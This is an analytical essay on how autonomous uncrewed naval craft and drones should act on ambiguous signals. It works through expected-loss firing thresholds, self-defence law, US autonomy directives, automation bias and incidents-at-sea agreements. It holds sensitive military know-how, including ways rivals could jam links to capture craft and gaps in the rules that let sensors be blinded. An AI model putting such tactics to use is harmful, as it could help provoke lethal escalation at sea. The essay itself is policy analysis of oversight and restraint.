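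People can also die because an attacker wrongly believes that a craft is empty. Panter notes that the U.S. Navy expected some of its large "uncrewed" vessels to carry small crews for years while the technology matured. A rival looking for Shugart's half-rung might see nobody on deck, fire on such a vessel and kill several sailors below. It would then have to persuade Washington that it had meant to destroy only a machine.

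## What should an autonomous system do when it cannot tell what a signal means?

An uncrewed boat can kill people on another craft if it fires by mistake, or be lost if it holds fire during a real attack. When its software puts the chance of attack at 49 percent, it still has to choose what to do without knowing whether the attack is real. No navy appears to have published a record of an autonomous craft making this choice in a crisis. The evidence comes from decision theory, legal argument, policy documents and simulated missions, and the real incidents involved people in submarines, air defence units and warning centres.

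### When is it worth firing?

Suppose for now that the boat can only fire or hold fire. If it fires at a craft that was not attacking, its government pays the cost of a wrongful shot, W. If it holds fire during a real attack, its government pays the cost of the resulting loss, H. With p as the chance of attack, firing costs (1 − p) × W on average and holding fire costs p × H. Firing is the cheaper choice when

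p > W ÷ (W + H)

The boat should therefore fire only if the chance of attack exceeds the cost of firing wrongly divided by the two costs added together. Let a wrongful shot cost 50, on an invented scale, and compare two possible targets of the attack:

- a crewed ship worth 100: 50 ÷ (50 + 100) ≈ 33%
- an uncrewed craft worth 5: 50 ÷ (50 + 5) ≈ 91%

At 49 percent, a crewed ship following this rule fires, because its expected loss is 49 if it holds fire and 25.5 if it fires. An uncrewed craft holds fire, because its expected loss is still 25.5 if it fires but about 2.5 if it holds fire.

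In the earlier example that produced the 49 percent, attackers were 18 times as likely as other craft to make a close approach. On those figures, the crewed ship would be justified in firing after one close approach if more than about 1 in 37 encounters were attacks. The uncrewed craft would be justified only if more than a third of encounters were attacks, a rate that seems more typical of a war than a crisis.

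The sum changes if the uncrewed craft is not the only thing at stake.

| Situation | Cost of firing wrongly | Cost of holding fire wrongly | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed craft alone | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Uncrewed craft with secret equipment worth another 45 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Uncrewed craft whose attacker has an even chance of going on to destroy a crewed ship | 50 | 55 | 48% |
| Crewed ship, when a wrongful shot could start a war | 200 | 100 | 67% |

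At an estimate of 49 percent, the boat carrying secret equipment would hold fire and the boat screening a crewed ship would shoot, even though their thresholds are only two points apart and all the losses used in the calculation are guesses. The calculation helps identify which facts matter, but it is far too rough to decide a close case. Protecting secret equipment is also a poor reason to shoot at people if the craft could erase its data or sink itself.

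A crisis makes an attack more likely, but it also makes a wrongful shot more harmful, so a program that raised only its estimate of the likelihood of attack would become too quick to fire. The calculation also assumes that a shot always stops the attack. If it works only half the time, the crewed ship's threshold rises from 33 to 50 percent.

### What could it do instead?

The boat usually has better options than shooting or doing nothing. If the patrol time lost by leaving the area counts as a loss of 1, then at 49 percent leaving has a lower expected loss than either. But the other side will interpret whatever the boat does, and some responses depend on a communications link that the other side may be jamming.

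| Default | What the other side may conclude | If the link is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | The craft missed the signal, or its owner is defying it | Still works, but a rival may take the steady course for a refusal |
| Withdraw | The warning worked and would work again | Works with a stored route, so jamming becomes a cheap way to clear the area |
| Repeat a query | The craft has noticed and is unsure | Radio may fail too; lights and loudspeakers still work |
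| Make a small test manoeuvre | The craft is complying, dodging or lining up an attack | Works, but software alone must judge the reaction |
| Call a human | Nothing, until the human acts | Fails, so the craft needs a second default |
| Respond without lethal force | The craft objects; a dazzling light or jamming may look like the start of an attack | Works if someone authorised it in advance |

An autonomous system that holds course while it contacts a human looks the same from outside as one that is ignoring the signal. An Iranian general treated the RQ-4's steady track in 2019 as a refusal, and a patrol boat that holds course for two minutes while waiting for its supervisor could give the same impression. The boat would do better to slow down and flash its lights while it waits, so the other captain can see that something has changed.

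A test manoeuvre can supply information as well as time. Suppose the boat turns away, and 90 percent of attackers would follow it but only 40 percent of captains who wanted to frighten it would. If the other craft follows, the estimated probability of an attack rises from 49 to about 68 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 14 percent. A crewed ship with a threshold of 33 percent would fire in the first case but not the second. The uncrewed boat, with a threshold of 91 percent, would hold fire in both, though the result may help it choose between staying and leaving. Turning away is also safer than turning towards the other craft, because turning towards it could frighten its crew into shooting.

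Cutting the communications link removes the supervisor when the boat most needs one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys, 2020) opens with a crewed example from the Cuban missile crisis. American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Its officers had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and some thought the Americans were trying to sink them. The officers had nuclear torpedoes and permission to use them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe it was an attack and refused his consent, which was enough to stop the launch under Soviet procedure.

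The submarine's officers could not ask what the signal meant, so it mattered a great deal that they held fire when they disagreed. Software can have a similar default. Leys proposes a timer for autonomous craft that lose contact during a war. After, say, 72 hours without confirmation that the fighting continues, the craft would stop hunting for targets and could fire only against an immediate threat. Very low frequency radio carries little data, but it could carry a message that the war is over.

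In a crisis, the same principle suggests that any authority to use force should expire unless someone renews it. If a boat gained that authority when its communications link failed, anyone with a jammer could trigger the change.

### May a state use force to save an empty boat?

Trumbull's *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* describes unit self-defence as a right, and even an obligation, of military personnel to protect themselves and their units against attack or imminent attack. A machine has no rights, and its operator may be safely ashore, so the dispute is about whether a government may endanger people to protect an uncrewed craft.

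Leys thinks that before a war has begun, an autonomous system may often have no right to fire in defence of itself alone. Force in self-defence must be proportionate to the attack, so if an attack threatens only the machine and firing back would endanger people, the law may require the machine to hold its fire. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, supports the opposite view, because it assumes that an attack on "property or persons" can justify self-defence. Leys suspects that this assumption comes from the law governing conduct during a war, in which military equipment is a lawful target, and doubts that it applies to the decision to start fighting. Leys does not claim to have settled the question.

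The International Court of Justice has not settled the question either. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the court did not exclude the possibility that mining a single warship could give rise to a right of self-defence, but it rejected the American claim in that case, which involved a crewed warship. The United States also sets a lower bar than the court for what counts as an armed attack. SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from a Chinese research group, argues that the American naval handbook lowers the threshold for self-defence and that Washington should have negotiated such a change with other maritime powers. If a rival rammed an uncrewed boat, an American lawyer might find a right to respond with force and a Chinese lawyer might disagree.

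The law on mistakes is harsher than the firing calculation. Under American rules of engagement, a shot is judged by what the force knew at the time, but the International Court of Justice held in *Oil Platforms* that the test of necessity is "strict and objective". On Leys's reading, a state whose craft fires at a supposed attacker is responsible if there was no attack, however reasonable the estimate was. If the estimated chance of attack was 49 percent, the state would more likely than not be in the wrong. Leys mentions the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's proposal that the state pay compensation for a "war tort" without having to accept moral blame. This might soften the consequences, and it would give both governments a way to back down.

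Leys also asks whether a state has any right to strike back when an autonomous craft fires on it without a human order. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice distinguished sending fighters from supplying weapons, and a self-directing boat might count as a weapon. This argument seems weak, because the weapons in Nicaragua's complaint went to somebody else's fighters, whereas a navy's own patrol boat remains under that navy's control. Leys expects scepticism too, and suggests treating small attacks of this kind like minor border clashes, for which a state is responsible but which give the victim no right to go to war.

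Leys would program swarms to follow the cautious legal view. Suppose a missile battery's radar locks on to a swarm patrolling a disputed border, and the swarm calculates that a missile would destroy 5 to 10 percent of its drones. The drones would be allowed to dodge, but they could not fire until the missile had exploded, unless the attack threatened human life. This matches the calculation above, in which waiting risks little when the craft is uncrewed. A lone boat might be destroyed before it could fire back, but its government could still respond.

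### What American policy requires

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. As of March 2026, it was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). People who worked on that update explained in War on the Rocks that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each use of force.

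The directive instead asks for designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight". People who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The directive also requires testing, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways (AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*).

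None of this covers how a patrol boat should respond to a warning shot. The closest rule, in the 2012 text, was that a weapon unable to finish an engagement in the intended time should stop or ask its operator. That rule covers delay but not doubt about what another craft means. The same text, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of an "unintended engagement", which it defined as damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend as targets. This definition plainly covers a boat that shoots at a trawler. It fits less well when the boat correctly identifies a rival's warship but mistakes a threatening pass for an attack, because the operators may have meant the warship to be a target if it attacked.

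The 2023 version also exempts some weapons from review by senior officials if the weapons defend uncrewed vessels, operate under an operator's supervision and select only equipment as targets. This eases approval for weapons that protect vessels with no crew at risk, although a boat targeted as equipment may have a crew.

Supporters and critics agree that the 2023 revision made few substantive changes. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for approvals and a new working group, but Breaking Defense reported no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the risks.

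A larger change to the 2023 directive may be coming. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised version appears to have been published by early December. The memorandum favours faster adoption of AI, but also calls for systems that people can monitor and correct.

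Other decisions that year pointed towards fewer restrictions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Pentagon's coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. Written rules may also have less effect than they seem to. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a congressional watchdog found in October that Pentagon projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

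### Orders that people and software can both check

The directive leaves the details open, so what a boat does when it is unsure depends on its mission orders. An officer may write these in ordinary language, which a programmer then translates into code that the officer can't read. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) tried to solve this problem in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a project of the Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon. They write the orders in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines each thing in the mission and how it relates to the others. Software then checks the orders for contradictions, and a simulation shows what the craft would do.

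Consider four orders for a patrol boat:

1. Stay in the area until Friday.
2. Leave at once if anyone fires at you.
3. Do not fire unless the supervisor confirms the target.
4. Return fire if an attack threatens a crewed ship.

Each order is sensible on its own, but a checker would find that the first two conflict if someone fires on Thursday, and that the last two conflict if someone attacks a crewed ship while the link is down. The officer would then have to decide before the boat sailed, rather than during an attack, which order takes priority.

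Brutzman and colleagues applied their method to four missions of increasing difficulty: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, stopping pirates, and responding to a decoy. In the decoy mission, an adversary makes a hospital ship give off the electronic signature of a warship. If the swarm reacts at once, it attacks the ship and commits a war crime. Under the second version of the orders, a human must confirm the identification and authorise lethal force, and the swarm does not counterattack automatically. The missions also serve as qualifying stages, so a craft would have to show that it can save lives close to its commander before it was allowed to carry weapons far away.

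The paper concludes that such orders, together with digitally signed messages, now make human control possible over long distances and despite jamming and deception. The decoy mission makes a good case for the confirmation step, but because the method's designers wrote the mission, it cannot show how the method would fare against an opponent who acts in ways they did not anticipate. Signatures let the craft reject false orders, but real orders still cannot get through a jammed link. A more basic problem is that the checker can prove that the boat will leave if its software reports gunfire, but not that the software will recognise gunfire or tell a warning shot from an attack.

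### Would restraint invite capture and probing?

The main objection to this caution is that rivals will learn about it and exploit it. China and Iran have already seized American uncrewed craft and faced few consequences. If a rival believes a boat will never fire without permission, it can jam the link to the boat's operators and tow the boat away.

In the firing calculation, losing one boat counts as a loss of 5. If one unopposed capture encouraged nine more, the loss from holding fire would be 50, and the threshold for firing would fall from 91 to 50 percent. Leys accepts that cautious settings could make a craft "under-aggressive", but replies that wrongly holding fire may lose an advantage, while wrongly firing may break the law and escalate the conflict. That is a good answer for one encounter, but it does not address a rival that learns from repeated encounters.

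Capture is also not very ambiguous. Once sailors have attached a towline to the boat, the question is whether to shoot people who are stealing a machine. Leys's rule about absorbing the first blow doesn't cover this case, because the sailors may take the boat without ever striking it.

Escorts are the most obvious protection. Iran released the Saildrones in 2022 after American warships arrived. But an escort cancels much of the saving from having no crew. A crewed escort close to the boat also brings back the 33 percent threshold, because a craft approaching the boat may threaten the ship too. Keeping the escort some distance away, but near enough to pursue a captor, would reduce that danger.

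The owner can also respond later, after people have looked at the evidence. The boat holds fire and sends its recordings home, and its government can then protest, impose sanctions or send a ship. Leys would require an autonomous weapon to preserve its data before firing, in effect with a flight recorder, which would also be useful when the weapon doesn't fire. Jamming could also block the boat's transmissions, so a second craft nearby should keep a copy of the recordings. But a delayed response may never come. Governments tend to be restrained after losing a drone, and a rival may correctly guess that nobody will do much about a small boat.

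A third reply is to vary the boat's reactions within firm limits. It might sound its siren at 400 metres one day and 700 the next, or sometimes leave and sometimes stay, but it would never fire without a human decision. A rival then couldn't learn the exact distance at which it reacts. But too much variation would make the signals unclear, because a captain who hears a siren earlier than usual may think that relations have worsened. It would be wiser to vary when the boat acts and keep the meaning of each act fixed. The case for varying reactions is only theoretical, and doing so would do little to stop a captor who isn't deterred by a siren.

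These measures make capture slower and more embarrassing for the captor, but they do not prevent it. A navy that cannot accept losing the occasional boat should probably not send one without an escort. Arming the boat to defend itself would risk lives to save a machine that the navy bought partly because it was expendable.

### The person who gets the call

Most of these arrangements end with a human decision, which helps only if the human adds some judgment. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for errors, can prevent this. In Leys's example, the American Patriot air-defence system mistook American or British jets for hostile targets three times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and an operator had only seconds to override it. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system ran largely automatically and that its operators "were trained to trust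 the system's software."

Suppose a patrol boat's software wrongly reports 100 attacks. A supervisor who examined the evidence independently each time would catch 80 of the errors. If the same supervisor accepted the software's label without checking in nine cases out of ten, they would catch only 8, even though a human would still have approved every shot.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) suggests that users tend to overrate a new technology and stop checking it, then may underrate it after it has improved. Horowitz's example of useful doubt is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who saw a warning of an American nuclear attack in 1983 and reported a malfunction. Petrov was right, but a supervisor who dismissed every alarm would also be right most of the time. On a patrol boat, where nearly all the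 alarms may be false, supervisors could easily get used to dismissing them and miss a real one.

The definition of an autonomous weapon affects which systems are scrutinized, and therefore who is protected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the lack of agreement on that definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If it does not, a program that labels a boat hostile and leaves a tired officer to press the button might escape the scrutiny that a self-firing gun would receive.

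A navy could reduce the bias by showing supervisors the track and the camera picture before the software's verdict, and by including false alarms in their training. The Patriot crews were protecting people and had seconds to decide, but a supervisor protecting only an empty boat can keep thinking even at the risk of losing it. If no answer comes, the boat should hold fire rather than treat silence as consent, because it cannot tell whether the supervisor is still thinking or never received the call.

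## What do existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air say about uncrewed craft?

Navies have had written rules for close encounters since the 1970s. A programmer deciding what an uncrewed patrol boat should do when it cannot interpret a signal might reasonably start with these rules, because the other captain probably knows them too. But nearly all of them were written with crewed ships and aircraft in mind, and the record of how well they work comes from crewed encounters.

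The rules' definitions may exclude an uncrewed craft, in which case the rules require no care toward it or from it. Even if the rules cover it, they may depend on visual or audible signals that it cannot detect.

| Rules | Do they cover uncrewed craft? | Who is supposed to receive the signals? | Could a machine receive them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCSEA (1972) | Not aircraft; probably not warships | Officers on the bridge, by flag, lamp or radio | Yes for coded signals; spoken messages are harder |
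| US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities (1989) | Aircraft yes; ships arguably | Commanders and aircrews, mostly by radio | Only with a relay to an operator or speech software |
| CUES (2014) | Some aircraft; not vessels | Bridge crews, by English phrases and coloured flares | Flares yes, with a camera; phrases as above |
| US–China understandings (2014 and 2015) | Not warships; unclear for aircraft | Bridge crews and pilots | Only if the craft carries the usual radios |
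| COLREGs, the international collision rules | Yes, if the craft counts as a vessel | A lookout, by sight and hearing | Mostly, because lights and whistle blasts follow fixed patterns |
| Interception signals for aircraft | Written for civil aircraft | A pilot looking out of the cockpit | Only with a camera pointing the right way |

### What INCSEA bars

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and both sides' ships and aircraft made threatening moves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Smith's *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* explains that the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs treated the subject as a practical matter and kept politics out of it. The American navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed the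 Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the main rules. Ships must stay well clear of each other, and a ship watching another must avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it. Crews must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges. Pilots must approach with great caution and must not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.

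Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), a crew may shadow a ship from a safe distance but may not point a weapon at it. The agreement does not mention warning shots by name, but a gunner can hardly fire one without aiming roughly towards the ship and sending a shell near it. INCSEA prevents misunderstandings mainly by banning the most ambiguous signals, and does not define what they mean.

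The parties did agree on meanings for more innocent activities. Britain and the Soviet Union signed a similar agreement in 1986, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement concerning the Prevention of Incidents at Sea beyond the Territorial Sea* (1987) includes its table of special signals. A crew sends the group YV1 and then a short code, such as one of these:

- RT7, followed by a number: I shall approach your starboard side to a distance of that many hundred metres.
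- PJ3: Caution, my steering has failed.
- UY10: I am checking my gunnery systems.
- ZL2: Do you understand? Please acknowledge.

These codes address some of the doubts that make encounters dangerous, such as whether a turning gun is a routine test or an erratic course is due to a broken rudder. A captain can lie in code as easily as in words, but the captain's navy may then have to explain the lie when the two sides next meet. Software could decode these signals without guesswork once it received them.

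The crew of the glider's parent ship could have used two of the codes when China took an American underwater glider in 2016. IR3 means that a ship is recovering survey equipment, and NB1 gives the direction of survey equipment that is not attached to the ship. China was not a party to these agreements, and its sailors might have taken the glider anyway. But a nearby parent ship can use the codes to help protect an uncrewed craft that cannot signal for itself.

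The parties standardised messages that reassure, and none of the more than 40 signals in the table is a threat. A captain can announce a gunnery exercise and ask others to keep clear, but there is no code for "turn away or I will fire", so captains have to improvise coercive messages.

The rules also leave distances vague. Terms such as "well clear" suit an experienced officer, who can allow for the weather and the size of the ships, but a programmer has to turn them into numbers, which the other side will not know. Fixed distances in the rules would be easier for software to follow, but also easier for a rival to probe. INCSEA set up a committee to consider whether they would be workable, but the protocol that followed its first meeting, in 1973, dealt with simulated attacks on non-military ships.

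The American and Russian navies each report incidents to the other country's naval attaché in their own capital, and they meet every year to review them. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington protested about alleged Soviet violations and some officials considered postponing that year's review, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). The meetings have nevertheless continued. Copp's *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016) reported that the two navies still met after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when they had little other regular contact. They met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

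The review may be the most useful part of the agreement for uncrewed craft. An officer on a bridge can sometimes settle a misunderstanding by radio, but a navy may learn only from recordings that its uncrewed boat's software misread a signal. At a regular private meeting, the navy can admit the error and hear how the boat's behaviour looked from the other ship.

### Did INCSEA work?

Incidents had become far rarer by 1985 than before INCSEA, according to Navy Secretary John Lehman, whom the Federation of American Scientists quotes. CNAS, citing the best-known study of the agreement, Sean Lynn-Jones's *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), concludes that it reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the two navies but did not eliminate them.

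INCSEA may not have caused the fall in incidents, because the two governments signed it while their relations were generally improving, which might have calmed their navies anyway. Lehman's remarks are more persuasive because he made them in 1983, when relations were very poor, and still said that this part of them was "getting better rather than worse". If the number of incidents had depended only on political relations, it should have risen again by then.

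Any count also depends on what crews report. In 2022 the U.S. Navy told its commanders that they were under-reporting incidents with Russia, and that this weakened the Navy's position at the annual meeting. A supervisor responsible for several uncrewed boats might report even less, particularly if nobody watched the recording of an encounter that ended harmlessly. But a navy could program its boats to file a report after every close approach.

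People often cite a Black Sea incident as evidence of INCSEA's limits. On 12 February 1988, a Soviet frigate deliberately bumped the American cruiser Yorktown, and another Soviet ship bumped the destroyer Caron. The American ships were crossing Soviet territorial waters under the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to pass through peacefully. CNAS lists Soviet "shouldering" in the 1980s as a case of a state breaking an agreement that had become inconvenient.

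The Black Sea collisions are better evidence that INCSEA covered too small an area than that the Soviet navy ignored it. INCSEA concerns the high seas, and the 1986 British–Soviet text expressly applies only beyond the territorial sea. The collisions happened in waters that both the American and Soviet governments accepted were Soviet territorial waters. The two governments later addressed the dispute in a separate joint statement on innocent passage.

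The same limit would cause trouble for uncrewed craft. When Iran shot down an American RQ-4 drone in 2019, the two governments disagreed about whether it was inside the territorial limit, so they would also have disagreed about whether an agreement like INCSEA applied. They had no such agreement, and Iran was involved in five of the eight peacetime encounters described earlier.

### What counts as a ship or an aircraft?

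INCSEA became a model for other agreements. According to Raynova's European Leadership Network paper, *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed such agreements. Raynova notes that their texts differ only slightly, so a problem with a definition in one tends to appear in the others.

The British–Soviet text defines "aircraft" as military "manned" aircraft. It requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and be "manned by a crew who are under regular armed forces discipline". INCSEA has similar definitions, which is why Shugart wrote that Russia's treatment of the American Reaper in 2023 would have violated the agreement only if the Reaper had carried a crew. The text supports that reading, since the Reaper is uncrewed.

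It is less clear whether the agreement covers uncrewed boats. The British–Soviet text does not state that a warship's crew must be aboard, so a lawyer could argue that sailors ashore "man" a remotely piloted boat. This would be harder to argue for an autonomous boat whose supervisors never steer it. The definition of "ship" also includes auxiliary ships belonging to the armed forces, without mentioning a crew, so a navy might try to bring an uncrewed survey boat under the agreement by classing it as an auxiliary. A rival that wanted to tow an uncrewed boat away could reject either argument.

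Both kinds of ship must also belong to the armed forces. CNAS points out that contractors have operated Saildrones for the American navy in the Persian Gulf, and that an observer cannot easily verify who is operating one. A contractor's boat could fall outside the definition even if the parties removed every reference to a crew.

Britain and Russia have tried to close part of this gap. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol of amendments to the Agreement* (2021) contains changes that the two governments signed in Moscow on 27 May 2021. One article deletes "manned" from the definition of aircraft, which would bring drones under the agreement. The protocol does not change the definition of a warship.

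The protocol would also require ships to contact each other when they come within two nautical miles by day, or three at night or in poor visibility. This gives programmers exact distances to use, and a rival gains little by testing them because crossing them triggers a conversation rather than a shot. A new code, QG5, would mean that the ship receiving it is in an area announced as temporarily dangerous and must leave immediately. It is the closest signal in the table to a coercive demand, although it does not specify what will happen if the ship stays.

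The protocol would also ban deliberate jamming of the other side's communications. The ban would protect the link between a drone and its operator, but it would also rule out one of the milder ways to stop a drone that keeps approaching. Marines on the USS Boxer used jamming for this purpose in 2019. A crew that followed a strict ban might wait longer and then have to choose between shooting the drone and letting it come closer.

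In May 2021, about nine months before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia and the UK, a NATO member, agreed that their crews should treat each other's drones with the same care as crewed aircraft. According to the UK Parliament's *Protocol, done at Moscow on 27 May 2021, of amendments* (2021), the government submitted the protocol to Parliament on 16 June 2021. It was not in force then and does not appear to have come into force since.

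### The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities

The United States and the Soviet Union had already adopted broader definitions in 1989. Their *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) defines an aircraft as any military aircraft except a spacecraft, so it covers drones. It defines a ship as any warship or auxiliary ship of the armed forces. It does not define "warship", which leaves room to argue that the crew requirement in the general law of the sea still applies.

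The agreement covers more kinds of craft than INCSEA but fewer kinds of behaviour. It applies in peacetime to four activities:

- entering the other side's territory by accident or because of an emergency
- using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment
- hampering the other side's forces, in a way that could cause harm, inside a "special caution area" that both governments have designated
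- interfering with command and control networks in a way that could cause harm

Neither agreement protected the Reaper in 2023. INCSEA covers reckless flying near another aircraft but excludes drones. The 1989 agreement covers drones, but its list of activities includes dumping fuel on one over the Black Sea only if the two governments have designated the area, and it does not include hitting the propeller.

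The agreement covers jamming more clearly. It defines interference as hampering, interrupting or limiting the systems used to control personnel and equipment, which describes an attack on a drone's communications link fairly well. The interference must also be capable of causing harm, so jamming that could make a drone crash would count. But if the drone is programmed to fly safely home when it loses its link, the jamming side could argue that it had endangered nothing.

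A force that detects interference may tell the other side. If the other side finds that it is causing the interference, it must stop quickly. An annex supplies standard phrases for reporting dangerous interference or a harmful laser. An autonomous craft could send such a report automatically, unless the interference had also blocked the channel needed to send it.

Under the agreement, personnel who cannot communicate by radio should try visual signals and also contact others in their own forces, who can raise the matter through other channels. An operator ashore who loses a drone's link could contact them at once. The agreement defines a commander as the individual with authority to command or lead a craft and does not require that person to be aboard, so an operator could fill the role.

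Its radio procedures fit uncrewed craft less well. When the two sides' aircraft come into visual contact, their aircrews must monitor 121.5 or 243.0 MHz, the standard emergency frequencies. If a drone's camera is pointing at the sea, its operators may not know that another aircraft is in sight. They could solve this by monitoring the frequencies constantly, but only if the drone can relay what it receives.

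The two governments also agreed to test their communications channels. Iran and the United States had no comparable arrangement in 2019. Both sides would have learned from a routine test call whether the RQ-4's operators could hear Iran's controllers.

### CUES

CUES is a looser arrangement among Pacific navies, including those of China, Russia and the United States. China opposed earlier drafts because their wording suggested that the code might be legally binding. Military officers described the version adopted in 2014 as only a "rules of the road" manual, according to gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*, and it was not meant to settle territorial disputes.

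Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* reports that CUES gives crews a list of English terms and a set of red, yellow and green flares for different situations. The code also advises commanders not to shine lights on a ship's bridge or into a cockpit, and not to simulate an attack by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at another country's vessel. The advice on radar is useful for uncrewed craft because a suitable receiver can detect a fire-control beam without interpreting anyone's behaviour.

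Flares are harder for software to interpret. It could learn to recognise three colours, but a flare's meaning also depends on who fired it and where. A ship's officers can look up the colour in the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) and then check whether the listed meaning makes sense in the circumstances. A drone's software would have to decide whether a red light in the sky is a CUES signal, an ordinary distress flare or a decoy.

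Shugart finds that CUES excludes uncrewed vessels from its definition of warships and offers no way to communicate with uncrewed systems or between them. In his longer report for CNAS, he notes that CUES mentions uncrewed aircraft, although it would need updating for fully autonomous ones. Like the British–Russian protocol, CUES addresses uncrewed aircraft more fully than uncrewed boats. One likely reason is that the legal definition of a warship included a crew long before navies had uncrewed boats, and other rights depend on that definition.

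MarineLink reported in 2015 that American military officials credited CUES and related agreements with preventing further incidents as severe as two recent ones. A Chinese ship had nearly collided with the cruiser Cowpens in December 2013, and a Chinese fighter had flown dangerously close to an American patrol aircraft in August 2014. The officials had only about a year of experience with the code, and serious incidents are rare enough that a year without one may be weak evidence that the code works. In 2018 a Chinese warship again came close to hitting an American destroyer in the South China Sea.

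The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) can help crews who want to avoid a misunderstanding, but an official quoted by Naval Technology acknowledged that "if you're intent on causing trouble, you're going to cause trouble". When a captain harasses a patrol to make it leave, the patrol usually understands why, so there is no misunderstanding for CUES to prevent.

### The US–China understandings

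In 2014 China and the United States signed a memorandum on air and maritime encounters, and in 2015 they added a supplement on encounters between aircraft. Shugart's analysis identifies gaps in how both documents cover uncrewed craft. The 2014 definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The 2015 rules for avoiding collisions are ambiguous when one aircraft is uncrewed, and they give little guidance on how two uncrewed aircraft should behave towards each other.

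The memorandum's list of acts that commanders should avoid also has a gap. It discourages shining lights at a ship's bridge or a laser at its personnel, because either could blind someone. It does not discourage blinding an uncrewed boat's cameras, interfering with its systems or jamming its control link. A crew could therefore leave an autonomous boat unable to see the ships around it without doing anything on the list.

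Some other agreements protect equipment as well as people. Raynova notes that the American, British and German agreements with Moscow originally had no laser clause, but all the later ones forbid lasers that endanger a crew's health or damage equipment. The 1989 agreement and the British–Russian protocol contain similar wording. American and Chinese negotiators would therefore have a precedent for protecting equipment.

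A ban on damaging an uncrewed boat's sensors might not cover a laser that dazzles its camera, because the picture may return to normal when the beam moves away. But if the boat steers by that camera, losing it for a minute could cause a collision. CNAS avoids this problem by proposing that both sides agree not to blind the sensors that uncrewed craft use to navigate and avoid collisions.

The communication rules assume each craft carries the usual radios, but Shugart warns that some uncrewed craft may not. A larger boat could easily carry a marine radio, but the radio has to connect to someone or something that can reply. If an autonomous boat plays a recorded message whenever another ship calls, that ship's captain may think a person has heard the call and is refusing to answer the question.

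According to Shugart, the 2014 memorandum also states that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent. This would be valuable protection for uncrewed boats, which are much easier to take than crewed ones, but it would be of little use if the definitions excluded them. China seized the American glider two years after signing the memorandum, and did not treat it as a military vessel when explaining the seizure.

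### Signals for intercepted aircraft

Pilots use a separate set of signals when one aircraft intercepts another. The rules for these signals come from the Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation and exempts military aircraft from most of its requirements. ICAO (2015), the United Nations aviation agency, explains that the rules of the air over the high seas are those made under the convention.

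An intercepting pilot normally flies slightly above, ahead and to the left of the other aircraft, rocks the wings, then turns slowly. This means "You have been intercepted. Follow me." The other pilot answers by rocking the wings and following. If the interceptor breaks away sharply in a climbing turn, the other aircraft may proceed. A pilot who cannot comply switches all available lights on and off at regular intervals.

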